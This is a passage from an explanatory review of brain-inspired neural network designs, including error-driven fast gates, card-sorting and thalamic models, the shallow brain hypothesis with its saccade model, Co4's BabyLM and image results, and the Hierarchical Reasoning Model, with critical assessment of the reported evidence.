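| Specialised and strong | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
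| Unspecialised | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The gates switch faster when the weights are strong and specialised, because the error then strongly pushes one gate to close and the other to open. When the weights are specialised but weak, the pushes are in the right directions but small, so the gates switch slowly. When the weights are unspecialised, the error pushes both gates the same way, which the penalty on their sum resists. No gate setting would solve task 2 anyway, because neither module can perform it, so the network has to change its weights instead and overwrites task 1.

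The gates protect the weights in return. Just after the switch, module 1 still has an open gate, so the error starts to pull its weights towards task 2. The damage depends on how long the gate stays open. For two equally specialised modules, Sandbrink and colleagues derived an exact formula for the specialisation s that remains during a switch:

s = √(1 − (τ_c / 2τ_w)(1 − d²))

where d is the difference between the gates, which goes from 1 through 0 to −1 as one closes and the other opens. In the main simulation τ_c was 0.03 and τ_w was 1.3. Halfway through the switch, when d is 0, the modules have therefore lost about 0.6% of their specialisation. With gates no faster than the weights, they would have lost 29%. The two effects reinforce each other: specialised weights make the gates quicker, and quicker gates leave the weights more specialised.

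In the simulations, the network at first relearned each task after every switch. Over several blocks, its modules came to specialise in different tasks, and it began to switch between tasks by changing its gates, faster each time. A version without the penalties or the difference in speed kept relearning. After training on three tasks, the gated network also learned sums of two of them much faster, because it could open two gates at once. It specialised more when the same total amount of training came in fewer, longer blocks, whereas ordinary networks usually do best when examples from all tasks are shuffled together.

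The evidence beyond this simple network is limited. Sandbrink and colleagues added the mechanism to an image network that had already learned to recognise handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy. The alternative task gave the digits new labels, so that a 4 counted as a 2 and a 5 as a 7. After the first few switches between tasks, the gated version recovered its accuracy quickly, while the ordinary one had to relearn each time. However, both tasks need the same visual features, so the gates only had to select between two sets of labels for the digits. The network needed no task label, but it was given the correct answer to every example and could detect a new task only from its errors.

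### Context from a stream of observations

Prediction can provide this correction without a teacher, because the next observation shows whether the last prediction was right. Hummos, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this principle to build NeuraGEM, the network described in *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts*. Its core is a 32-unit LSTM, gated by two further units that inhibit each other. Each gating unit connects to about 40% of the core, chosen at random, and multiplies the signals arriving there. After every observation, gradient descent adjusts the gating units with a step size of 0.5 and the core's weights with one of 0.001. The gating units also drift back towards zero unless errors keep moving them, and without this drift the model did not settle on a solution.

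The first test was to predict the next number in a noisy series. The numbers varied around an average of either 0.2 or 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the average changed without notice after 15 to 50 numbers. A single number may not reveal the current average, since 0.5 is equally likely under both. Hummos and colleagues compared NeuraGEM with plain LSTMs without gating units. An LSTM trained on short stretches of the series had to relearn the average after each change. One trained on stretches of 50 numbers adapted almost as well as an ideal statistical observer.

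The second LSTM had learned to infer the context, but it had also learned the usual timing of changes. In longer blocks, it reacted around the time a change would usually have come, and in shorter blocks it reacted too weakly to the actual change. NeuraGEM received only five numbers at a time. It made smaller errors than both LSTMs on new block lengths and on averages outside the training range, and extra noise affected it less.

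NeuraGEM had an additional way to learn in this comparison. The researchers froze the weights of all the models but kept adjusting NeuraGEM's gating units by gradient descent, and the plain LSTMs had no comparable units. Another version, in which the fast units fed into the core as ordinary extra inputs with learned connections, behaved broadly similarly. The improvement therefore seems to depend on having a few numbers that can be adjusted quickly in response to errors, whether or not those numbers multiply anything. Hummos and colleagues also trained a separate feedback network to calculate the adjustments directly from the errors, so that the finished model could switch contexts without gradient descent.

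The order of training also mattered in a second task, in which people and networks predicted the steps of short "stories" that followed one of two hidden sets of rules. When the same rules applied to 40 stories in a row, people and NeuraGEM learned them well, but a plain LSTM succeeded only when it trained on stretches of 200 steps. When the rules alternated with every story, people and NeuraGEM struggled, while the plain LSTMs did well. NeuraGEM's gating units had come to track an irrelevant step in the stories, and in some runs they continued to do so even after the stories came in blocks again. Switching off the gating units during the alternating phase restored later learning.

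This shared failure supports the network as a model of human learning. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* gives a related explanation of why people find alternating tasks hard, which is that the signal for one task lingers into the next. The failure is still a drawback in engineering, because developers can usually shuffle their training data, and an ordinary network then learns without these mechanisms. Fast gates suit systems that have to learn from events in the order they happen.

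### The card-sorting model

Doctors have long used the Wisconsin card-sorting test to look for damage to the frontal lobes. As *Multiple Levels of Control Processes for Wisconsin Card Sorts* describes it, the person sees four cards, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, and has to match further cards to these by colour, shape or number. The examiner says whether each match is right but not which rule applies, and changes the rule without warning after a run of correct matches.

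*A modeling framework for adaptive lifelong learning with transfer and savings* (Tsuda, Tye and colleagues, 2020) tested a model of the prefrontal cortex on this task. A gating network receives the card and the feedback, then passes the card to one of several expert networks, which chooses a pile. All the networks are LSTMs that learn from reward. When a new rule arrives, only the gating network trains at first, to see how well the existing experts can solve the problem. If performance remains too low, the model adds a new expert and trains it together with the gating network. The designer sets the required performance and the time allowed to reach it, but does not have to tell the model which rule applies.

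Given one expert in shape and one in colour, the gating network learned to sort by a new rule, number, almost perfectly before any expert had trained on it. A card with one blue triangle belongs on the first pile by both shape and number, and a card with one red circle belongs there by both colour and number. The gating network learned to send such cards to whichever expert would sort them correctly, and a new expert then took over most of the remaining cards. This transfer relies on overlaps between the rules that a less regular set of tasks might not have.

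After learning shape, colour and number in turn, the model also needed 78% fewer practice episodes than an ordinary recurrent network to regain its skill at shape. Retraining mainly changed the gating network and preserved what the experts had learned. However, adding experts also makes the model larger, and Tsuda and colleagues attribute part of the improvement from retraining the gate to this added capacity. The model's advantage is in learning the rules one after another. *Teaching artificial intelligence to adapt* (2020), a Salk Institute press release about the work, states that earlier models of the prefrontal cortex performed poorly on the card test, but Tsuda and colleagues write that many models can solve its classic form.

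The researchers imitated brain damage by cutting connections in the gating network while leaving the experts intact. Depriving the gating network of feedback about both rewards and its own previous actions multiplied errors by 10.5. Cutting connections to the LSTM's "forget" gate, which controls how much of its memory it keeps, multiplied errors by only 1.18 to 1.65. About a tenth of the extra errors from forget-gate damage were perseverative, meaning that the model kept following a rule that no longer applied. The proportion was below 2% after the other kinds of damage that raised errors.

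Prefrontal damage is also known to cause perseverative errors in people. *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel, 2019) linked these errors to damage in the right prefrontal cortex among 328 patients. The model matches patients only loosely, since nine-tenths of its extra errors were of other kinds, and the most patient-like result came from damaging a standard component of an LSTM. Models with a different layout can also perform the test. In *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers*, for example, basal ganglia units release one of three sorting rules through a loop with the thalamus. The paper evaluates this model against data from people with Parkinson's disease. Patient-like errors are therefore weak evidence for any particular layout.

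### Designs that add a thalamus

The thalamus could plausibly act as a gate because it can change how strongly cortical neurons influence one another. The model in *Thalamic regulation of frontal interactions in human cognitive flexibility* builds on evidence that input from the mediodorsal thalamus multiplies the strength of recurrent connections in the prefrontal cortex. The model's thalamus infers the context and rescales a whole cortical network at once through fixed random connections. The connections from cortex to thalamus can change with learning.

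In *Multiplicative couplings facilitate rapid learning and information gating in recurrent neural networks* (2025), Zhang, Altrabulsi and colleagues model the cortex as a recurrent network and the thalamus as a feedforward one, in which signals travel in only one direction. The output of one multiplies activity in the other, and the product also amplifies changes in the connections between neurons that are active together. They report 2 to 100 times faster learning in supervised, unsupervised and reward-based settings, and better memory and generalisation. One of their models pairs the prefrontal cortex with the mediodorsal thalamus to make context-dependent decisions.

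The benefit varies greatly with the task, as the range of 2 to 100 shows. It also doesn't depend on thalamic anatomy, because Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of coupling between the hippocampus and a neighbouring part of the cortex to model navigation. Their results support multiplication between two networks as a general technique, and the thalamus may be one place where the brain uses it.

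### The Miniature Brain Transformer

Few designers copy several brain regions and then test them one at a time. Jeong (2026), in *A Miniature Brain Transformer*, did both with a model of about 3.7 million parameters. A small transformer reads the input, and two memory banks, named after the left and right hippocampus, store information. Each bank can subtract the other's influence from its own updates. Jeong then added four parts:

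- A thalamic gate opens when the model's attention is concentrated on a few memory slots and closes when it is spread out. It has two parameters.
- An amygdala gate strengthens storage when the model retrieves an unusually strong signal from memory. It has one parameter.
- A prefrontal buffer keeps a slowly changing average of recent context and uses it to bias where the model looks in the banks. It has about 98,000 parameters.
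- A cerebellar path carries part of each memory update over to the next. It has two parameters.

Jeong trained the model on two tasks that were meant to use different banks. In one, it had to memorise 32 arbitrary pairs of symbols and recall the partners of four of them. In the other, it had to count from 0 to 9 and start again. Every version did the counting task perfectly. The table gives recall accuracy and the share of attention that went to the wrong bank.

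| Version | Recall accuracy | Attention to the wrong bank |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| Banks that inhibit each other | 5.2% | 25.3% |
| Banks that excite each other | 4.8% | 25.3% |
| Inhibiting banks and thalamic gate | 5.3% | 25.1% |
| The same, plus amygdala gate | 5.0% | 25.1% |
| The same, plus prefrontal buffer | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| The same, plus cerebellar path | 4.7% | 0.2% |

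With the prefrontal buffer, attention to the wrong bank hardly moved for ten passes through the data, fell from 25% to 3% on the eleventh, and then settled near zero. On Jeong's account, two identical banks inhibit each other equally, so neither can dominate. The buffer gradually comes to differ between the two tasks, which gives one bank an advantage that inhibition then magnifies. The thalamic and amygdala gates made almost no difference, and the cerebellar path only made the drop happen one pass earlier.

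None of this improved performance. The full model recalled slightly fewer pairs than the plain transformer, and all seven versions got about 95% of the recall questions wrong. Jeong attributes this to a lack of memory capacity. Specialised banks might be more useful in a model that could store the pairs, but this experiment offers no evidence that they would.

The ablation also leaves doubt about which brain-like feature caused the change in routing. Jeong concludes that the buffer and inhibition are both necessary, but every version with the buffer also had inhibiting banks, so the buffer was never tested alone. The buffer also added about 98,000 parameters, while the other parts added one or two each, and Jeong did not test an ordinary component of the same size in its place. Training used task labels to reward the model for sending each task to its assigned bank, so unlike NeuraGEM, the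 model did not have to discover that there were two tasks.

### Comparison with LSTM gates, expert routers and attention

Standard machine learning already uses gates widely. An LSTM updates each memory cell by the rule

m(next) = i × x + f × m(now)

where x is the new content, and the input gate i and forget gate f lie between 0 and 1. If f equals 1 − i and both are either 0 or 1, this is the Go/NoGo rule of O'Reilly and Frank. The update gate analysed in *Theory of Gating in Recurrent Neural Networks* plays a similar part by controlling how fast a unit takes in new information. A *mixture of experts*, a design common in large language models, has a router that chooses which few expert blocks process each token. The table compares these gates, and the weights that attention computes, with the error-driven ones.

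| Mechanism | What sets the gate | What the gate controls |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM gates | The current input and the network's own recent state | What a memory cell keeps, adds and passes on |
| Mixture-of-experts router | The current token, as the network represents it | Which expert blocks process the token |
| Attention | The match between the current token and earlier ones | How much information each earlier token contributes |
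| Fast gates of Sandbrink and colleagues and of Hummos and colleagues | Recent errors | Which modules or units take part |

Li, Milling and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks* that brain-like gating would add something new. They argue that an LSTM's gates are learned in the same training process as all its other parameters, with no separate signal to control them, whereas the brain adjusts its gating over several timescales according to the animal's state. They draw a similar contrast with mixtures of experts, in which specialisation emerges implicitly during training. They propose an explicit signal that selects a pathway and also controls which connections can learn, how fast they learn, and how much each task counts. The paper is a proposal and includes no experiments.

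Several of these features already exist. An LSTM's gates respond to the network's state at every step, though the rule that sets them stays fixed after training. In a mixture of experts, the error on a token doesn't change the weights of unchosen experts, just as a closed gate protects the unit behind it. This is close to the pathway-specific learning that Li and colleagues propose. They also list attention among existing attempts to imitate acetylcholine and noradrenaline. In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that columns of the cortex weigh signals from their neighbours in a way that resembles attention.

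Networks can also learn to gate themselves without built-in gates. Sandbrink and colleagues replaced their modules and gates with a plain, fully connected two-layer network. When the second layer learned faster and had suitable penalties, it came to act as a set of gates, and the first layer divided into modules for the separate tasks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* takes its gating scheme from one that an ordinary network learned when its tasks were mixed together. The LSTM that trained on long stretches of a series likewise learned to infer a hidden context without a dedicated module.

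That LSTM also shows the limit of the reply, because its inference became unreliable when contexts lasted longer or shorter than they had in training. NeuraGEM coped better. Its core was also an LSTM with the usual gates, but it added a small set of numbers that errors kept changing after the weights had stopped learning. Most LSTMs, routers and attention layers have no such numbers, so Li and colleagues are right that something is missing, though the missing part need not resemble a neurotransmitter or even multiply anything. Its usefulness would depend on feedback. A language model reading a text can check each prediction against the next word, but while writing an answer it has nothing to compare its words with until someone responds.

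## Adding a fast subcortical route beside a deep network

Gating modules such as the artificial thalamus rely on a main network to compute the output. Subcortical regions might also do some of the processing themselves and act before the cortex has finished. A network built on this idea has two routes from input to output, a deep one with many steps and a short one with few.

### The shallow brain hypothesis

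Neuroscientists usually describe the cortex as a hierarchy, in which each area passes its results up to the next. They inferred this order largely from where the fibres between areas end, and it inspired the stacked layers of deep networks. In 2023 Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru argued in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* that the hierarchy leaves out many of the cortex's connections. Their *shallow brain hypothesis* accepts the hierarchy but adds that every cortical area also exchanges signals directly with subcortical structures. According to the University of Amsterdam's *A new theory sheds light on the shallow structure of the brain* (2023), fast parallel computations and slow hierarchical ones coexist in the brain without interfering, and the fast ones can provide shortcuts to decisions that would otherwise take too long.

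The evidence is mainly anatomical. As *Imagination vs. routines* summarises the argument, even the primary sensory areas, at the bottom of the hierarchy, send fibres straight to the thalamus, basal ganglia and brainstem, and areas at every level receive subcortical input. In vision, for example, the eye sends signals through the thalamus to the visual cortex, and also directly to the superior colliculus in the upper brainstem. The superior colliculus connects to the nuclei that control the eye muscles, so a signal can travel from the eye to its muscles without passing through the cortex.

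Anatomy can't show how much these connections contribute to a decision. A fibre from the visual cortex to the brainstem might carry the decision, or it might only strengthen or weaken a decision made elsewhere. In *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks* (2026), Lee, Baracco and colleagues, including Suzuki and Pennartz, acknowledge that neither experiments nor computer models had yet proved that the brain's critical fast functions rely on the short routes. They also cite studies of brain damage in macaques, which indicate that the animals need the cortex to look away from a stimulus but not to look towards it.

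### A model of eye movements

Lee and colleagues built their model around this difference. In their task, a bar appears on a small simulated screen, followed by two squares of different brightness. If the bar is horizontal, the model should look at the brighter square (a *prosaccade*; a saccade is a quick jump of the eyes). If the bar is vertical, it should look at the darker square (an *antisaccade*), which in an animal requires suppressing the urge to look at the brighter one.

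In the first version, the cortical route is a small convolutional network, which slides filters across an image. It learns to recognise the two bars and to tell which square is brighter. A memory stores the rule until the squares appear, and fixed connections then combine the rule with the brightness comparison to choose left or right. The researchers set these connections by hand, so the model doesn't learn how to apply the rule.

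The subcortical route receives only the brightness of the two squares, not the bar, and passes it through 16 hidden units to two outputs. It learns to pick the brighter square. On antisaccade trials, the cortical unit that represents the "darker" rule inhibits this route. Two motor units, one for each direction, combine the outputs of both routes, and the first to reach an activity of 0.55 determines the choice.

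The model takes time to respond because its units change their activity gradually:

τ × (rate of change of r) = −r + f(input)

Here r is a unit's activity, f is its response function, and τ is 100 milliseconds. Suppose, for simplicity, that f leaves its input unchanged, and that a chain of these units is at rest when the first starts to receive a steady input of 1. The first unit's activity reaches 0.55 after about 80 milliseconds, the second's after about 184, and the third's after about 288. A route with fewer stages therefore responds sooner.

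The model chose correctly on nearly all trials under both rules. It took 189 milliseconds on average for prosaccades and 241 for antisaccades, compared with 179 and 231 in the experiments, so antisaccades were 52 milliseconds slower in both cases. The paper describes the experimental figures as monkey data, although its abstract refers to both humans and monkeys. Lee and colleagues did not adjust the model to reproduce the delay, but the design does make antisaccades slower, because inhibiting the fast route leaves the decision to the slow one.

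The second version replaces the convolutional network with a *predictive-coding* network, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and learns from the errors. Its three layers have 512, 144 and 16 units. The subcortical route now consists of two groups of 128 units, one for each square, which compete through 32 inhibitory units. Its connections are random and fixed. This version also made antisaccades more slowly than prosaccades.

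Lee and colleagues used the predictive-coding version to find out which route determines the response. They recorded which route reached the threshold first, using only prosaccade trials, where both are active. The subcortical route reached it first in most of the easy trials, and the cortex did so more often as the trials became harder.

The paper defines difficulty as the difference in brightness between the squares, which would make the most obvious comparisons the hardest. Either the definition is wrong or this result is the opposite of the one described. A wrong definition seems more likely, because the cortical route took longer on the trials labelled difficult, as one would expect if the squares were close in brightness.

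### Skip connections and early exits

Lee and colleagues do not report a test without the subcortical route, but removing it would probably slow the prosaccades and leave accuracy almost unchanged. The cortical route can work out the right answer under both rules, and it already does so alone on antisaccade trials.

The gain in speed exists only in simulated time. A computer running the model has to calculate both routes on every trial, which takes slightly more arithmetic than the cortical route alone. EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, credits the design with "more flexible and efficient processing" (EBRAINS's *Researchers simulate novel brain architecture for fast and flexible decision-making*), but the paper reports no measurements of computation or energy.

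Engineers already have two common ways to shorten the path through a deep network. A *skip connection* adds the output of an early layer to that of a later one. An *early exit* attaches a small classifier to an early layer and stops the calculation if that classifier is confident enough. The model of Lee and colleagues can be written in similar terms:

output = deep(x) + g × short(x)

where g is 1 for prosaccades and 0 for antisaccades. With g fixed at 1, this is an ordinary network with a parallel branch, much like a skip connection.

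Lee and colleagues reject the comparison with skip connections. They argue that a skip connection bypasses stages within one hierarchy, whereas their two routes are separate, compete with each other and meet only at the motor units. The cortex can also override the short route, which the task requires. An early exit based only on brightness would choose the wrong square with high confidence on every antisaccade trial.

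However, the override is a gate, and an engineer could add the same gate to an early exit. The network could then skip its deeper layers on prosaccade trials, which would save computation. Lee and colleagues did not test such a network. Their model offers a plausible explanation of why antisaccades take longer, but it provides little evidence that a separate subcortical route would improve an AI system.

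### Co4 and neurons with two kinds of input

Ahsan Adeel's group at the University of Stirling has taken the idea of a shallow brain further with Co4, which can process language in a single layer. *Single layer tiny Co4 outpaces GPT-2 and GPT-BERT* (Zain, Raza and Adeel, 2025) cites the shallow brain hypothesis as part of its motivation. However, Co4 has no subcortical route, and its assumptions about brain organisation come from a type of neuron inside the cortex.

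Some pyramidal neurons in the cortex collect input at two sites. Branches near the base receive sensory signals, and branches near the top receive context from elsewhere in the brain. When both sites are active at once, the neuron fires a rapid burst, which amplifies sensory signals that fit the context.

Co4 applies this principle to the numbers that a transformer uses for attention. For each token, a transformer calculates a *query*, which represents what information is relevant to the token, a *key*, which the transformer compares with other tokens' queries, and a *value*, which is the information the token passes on. A transformer layer calculates these once and then compares queries with keys. Co4 first lets the queries, keys and values modify one another to strengthen relevant information before attention begins.

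Adeel and Bilal (2026), in *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics*, give several sets of equations for this step in networks that process images and control simulated machines. In one of them, the query q and the key k first act as context for each other:

new q = q × (1 + k)

new k = k × (1 + q)

Their product c then acts as context for the value v:

new v = v² + 2v + c × (1 + |v|)

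The network replaces negative results with 0 and caps the rest at 6. If v is 0.5 and there is no context (c = 0), the new value is 1.25. Supportive context (c = 1) raises it to 2.75, and opposing context (c = −1) lowers it to 0. If v is 0 and c is 1, the new value is 1, so context can produce a signal without evidence. Adeel and Bilal compare this last case to dreaming and imagination.

Multiplying a query by 1 + k changes its gain, much as an artificial neuromodulator does. The 1 also acts like a skip connection, letting the original query through when there is no context. An engineer could add this mechanism to a network without referring to pyramidal neurons. Adeel and Bilal note that they first found a formula of this type by experimenting with speech recordings and video, and that it is consistent with detailed models of these neurons.

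Co4 also reduces the computation needed for attention. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, which takes about 262,000 comparisons for 512 tokens. Co4 instead uses a small set of learned queries, and with 24 of them the same text needs about 12,300. This reduction doesn't depend on the neuron-like formula, and *Perceiver*, a 2021 transformer, had already used a small set of learned queries.

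### Co4 in the BabyLM tests

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child might encounter. Its smallest track allows up to 10 million words of text and up to ten passes through it. Zain and colleagues trained a Co4 model with one layer and 8 million parameters for only two passes. They compared it with two 12-layer models supplied by the organisers, each trained for ten passes: GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and GPT-BERT, with about 30 million. By the usual estimate, training GPT-2 took roughly 80 times as much compute as training Co4, and training GPT-BERT took roughly 20 times as much.

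About 4.2 million of Co4's parameters are in the table that maps each of 16,384 possible tokens to 256 numbers. The steps in which queries, keys and values modify one another have no learned parameters.

The table shows the *zero-shot* results, meaning the models received no further training for the tests. Higher scores are better. Zain and colleagues compared GPT-2 with one configuration of Co4, called α, and GPT-BERT with another, called β.

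| Test | GPT-2 | Co4-α | GPT-BERT | Co4-β | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting eye movements in reading | 8.66 | 8.67 | 9.89 | 8.19 | – |
| Predicting reading times | 4.34 | 4.59 | 3.45 | 3.62 | – |
| Endings of invented words | 52.50 | 68.00 | 43.00 | 93.00 | – |
| Tracking objects moved between boxes | 13.90 | 26.71 | 33.96 | 41.36 | 20 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 49.90 | 50.01 | 49.49 | 50.11 | 50 |
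| Grammar (BLiMP) | 66.36 | 53.55 | 71.66 | 51.20 | 50 |
| Questions and dialogue (BLiMP Supplement) | 57.07 | 52.59 | 63.21 | 49.82 | 50 |

No single Co4 configuration beat both GPT-2 and GPT-BERT on most of the seven tests. Co4-α beat GPT-2 on five but GPT-BERT on only three, and Co4-β beat GPT-BERT on four but GPT-2 on only three.

Several of these wins mean little. Co4-α leads by only 0.01 in predicting eye movements, and all four models score at chance level on world knowledge. On the object-tracking test, which has five answer choices, GPT-2 scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

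Co4 did worst on grammar, where a model has to give a higher probability to the correct one of two similar sentences. Co4-α was right 53.55% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This test is among the most informative about what a model has learned. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that grammar scores rose with training in all the models they followed. Scores for reading times and for the endings of invented adjectives were not strongly related to the amount of training. Object tracking scores sometimes started high, fell and then recovered, so a model could do well on that test before learning much language. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) also treats object tracking, world knowledge and the BLiMP Supplement as noisier tests.

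Co4-β's learning rate was a twentieth of Co4-α's, and because its batches were larger, it made only about 600 updates in two passes. It scored close to chance on grammar, dialogue and world knowledge, yet it had the highest scores for object tracking and invented words. Those two scores are therefore hard to interpret as signs of efficient language learning.

A third configuration, Co4-γ, scored 62.40 on the BLiMP Supplement, above GPT-2 and slightly below GPT-BERT. It was better than either at matching questions to suitable answers, scoring 87.5% on the easier set, but much worse at word order in questions. Zain and colleagues did not choose it as their main configuration because it scored lower on most of the other tests.

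Zain and colleagues also trained Co4-α further on seven language tasks, a step known as *fine-tuning*. The model then scored higher than GPT-2 on six and higher than GPT-BERT on four.

| Fine-tuning task | GPT-2 | GPT-BERT | Co4-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 80.77 | 83.44 | 84.15 |
| Matching similar questions (QQP) | 62.45 | 72.03 | 62.73 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 66.91 | 68.07 | 69.05 |
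| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 51.12 | 46.86 | 44.25 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 65.72 | 68.28 | 66.01 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 56.83 | 56.12 | 59.71 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 61.54 | 65.38 | 67.31 |

These results are stronger. On five of the seven tasks, Co4 either beat both of the much larger models or came within 2.3 points of the better one. On the other two, it trailed GPT-BERT by more than nine points at matching similar questions and GPT-2 by almost seven on MNLI. Co4's winning margins were mostly small. It led GPT-2 by about 0.3 points on two tasks, and its largest lead, on pronouns, may amount to only three questions, since the scores correspond to 32 and 35 correct answers out of 52. Zain and colleagues searched 168 combinations of training settings for the pronoun task and 45 for each of the others,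 but they do not describe a similar search for the organisers' models.

GPT-2 is also an easy baseline to beat. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the following year's call for papers, describes it as "naive". Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training compute and average score in the smallest track, so low compute use was not in itself unusual there.

The compared models differ in size, depth and length of training, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of Co4's neuron-like formula. An ordinary one-layer transformer with 8 million parameters, trained for two passes, would be a much better test. Such controls mattered for an earlier BabyLM winner. When Loáiciga, Fysikoudi and Sayeed removed its extra training time in *Exploring smaller batch sizes for a high-performing BabyLM model architecture*, most of the advantage of its design disappeared.

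### Closer comparisons on images

Adeel and Bilal provide better-matched comparisons for images. They trained Co4 and a standard vision transformer with the same number of layers on three collections of small or reduced images. Co4 had 5–11% fewer parameters in each case. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

| Images | Layers | Co4 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
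| Mini-ImageNet | 1 | 39.2% | 14.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 4 | 45.4% | 36.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 30.9% | 9.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 40.2% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 75.2% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 80.3% | 80.2% |

Co4 was far better than the transformer with one layer, but most of its advantage disappeared with four. Extra layers evidently let the transformer learn much of what Co4's formula supplies from the start. One of the single-layer results is also uncertain, because another table in the paper shows Co4 scoring only 16% on Mini-ImageNet when it attends to 16 of 256 image patches, against 14% for the transformer.

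Adeel and Bilal also tested changes to the formula in a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. The full version reached 78% accuracy, compared with 68% when they left the values unmodified and 68–72% with three other changes. The modulation therefore contributes to the result. They see this as support for the biological mapping, but they compared their formula only with variations on it, and an ordinary learned gate in the same place might have done as well. The best formula also differed between tasks, and repeating the modulation with an internal feedback state made little difference.

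In simulated control tasks, Co4 learned faster than a transformer-based system trained with the same method and settings. After 1,000 episodes of learning to move a four-legged robot, Co4 scored 1,170 and the transformer-based system scored 121. These results suggest that the formula can speed up early learning in small networks.

The largest test used ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An eight-layer Co4 network with 53.4 million parameters classified 70.24% of the images correctly, while a 12-layer transformer with 86 million parameters reached 74.80%. A hybrid of four Co4 layers and two ordinary attention layers scored 75.01% with 41.6 million parameters. The hybrid result is promising, but Adeel and Bilal did not report a transformer of that size on ImageNet-1K, so the larger transformer may have had more parameters than it needed. They left comparisons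 with newer, more efficient image models to later work.

Both papers come from Adeel's own group, which has released code for the image experiments. The language model has been tested only at 8 million parameters, and Adeel and Bilal say it is still unknown whether Co4 would keep any advantage with very large amounts of compute.

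## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model on puzzles

Most of the tests described so far were run by the networks' own designers, but several outside groups have tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) by removing or replacing its parts. Wang, Li and colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, introduced HRM in June 2025 in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. It has 27 million parameters and learns each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, without first being trained on text. Wang and colleagues credit its results to a design modeled on the cortex, in which a slow module guides a fast one.

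### Two modules and a refinement loop

Each module is a four-layer transformer with its own state, which consists of 512 numbers for every cell of the puzzle. The designers intended the fast module for detailed computation and the slow one for planning. The states change as follows:

fast state ← F(fast state + slow state + puzzle)

slow state ← S(slow state + fast state)

F and S are the two modules, and the arrow means the result replaces the old state. In the puzzle experiments, F runs twice and then S runs once, and the model goes through this cycle twice. One pass therefore has six updates of four layers each, or 24 layers. An output layer then computes the answer from the slow state alone.

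The two modules run inside a refinement loop of up to 16 passes, and each new pass starts from the final states of the last one. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) puts the model's effective depth at 384 layers in *Less is More*, although the model stores parameters for only eight.

Wang and colleagues argue that the two speeds make this depth useful. An ordinary recurrent network tends to settle early, and further steps then change almost nothing. In HRM, each slow update gives the fast module a new state to settle towards, so the computation continues.

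During training, the model compares its answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts its parameters. The error signal travels back only through the last fast update and the last slow one. The standard method, backpropagation through time, would trace the error through every step. That takes much more memory, and neuroscientists doubt the brain could do it. Wang and colleagues justify their shortcut by assuming that the states have nearly reached a *fixed point*, where further updates would not change them.

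A halting rule determines how many passes the model makes. After each pass, the model estimates the chance that its current answer is entirely right and the best chance it could expect by continuing. It stops when the first estimate is higher. The rule saves training time, since the model averages fewer than two passes per puzzle on hard Sudokus. But Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) noticed in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the released code almost always runs the maximum number of passes during testing, regardless of the rule. When they applied the rule during testing, accuracy did not improve.

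### The evidence from the brain

Wang and colleagues cite three features of the brain as inspiration for the design. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower ones. Brain rhythms differ in speed, from theta waves at 4–8 cycles a second to gamma waves at 30–100. Feedback connections let the cortex refine its first response to an input. The researchers state, however, that the model's two modules do not correspond to particular rhythms.

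They also compared the trained model with recordings from mice, using a measure called the participation ratio. It estimates how many independent directions a group of units uses:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Four directions with equal variation give a PR of 4. If the amounts are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the PR is only about 1.9, because most of the variation is in one direction.

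In the mouse cortex, higher areas have a participation ratio (PR, a measure of effective dimensionality) about 2.25 times that of lower areas. In an HRM trained on Sudoku, the slow module's PR was 89.95, or 2.98 times the fast module's 30.22. Before training, the two were almost equal, at about 41 and 42, so the difference came from learning. Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational.

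The resemblance may also have a simpler explanation. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the slow state is just the model's current answer, encoded. Every Sudoku has a different answer, which could explain why the slow state's PR rose as the researchers included more puzzles while the fast state's stayed level.

### The puzzles and the claimed results

ARC-AGI is a collection of grid puzzles designed to test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, where an unstated rule, such as filling in every enclosed area, turns the first grid into the second. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and has two attempts to get every cell right. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder tasks that often combine several rules, though the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), states that people with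 no prior training can solve all of them.

Wang and colleagues created Sudoku-Extreme from puzzles that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard, along with some easier ones. A good solver program guesses and backtracks 22 times per puzzle on average, compared with 0.45 times for another recent collection. The training set contains 1,000 puzzles and the test set about 423,000. An answer counts only if the whole grid is right. A third test, Maze-Hard, asks for the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze.

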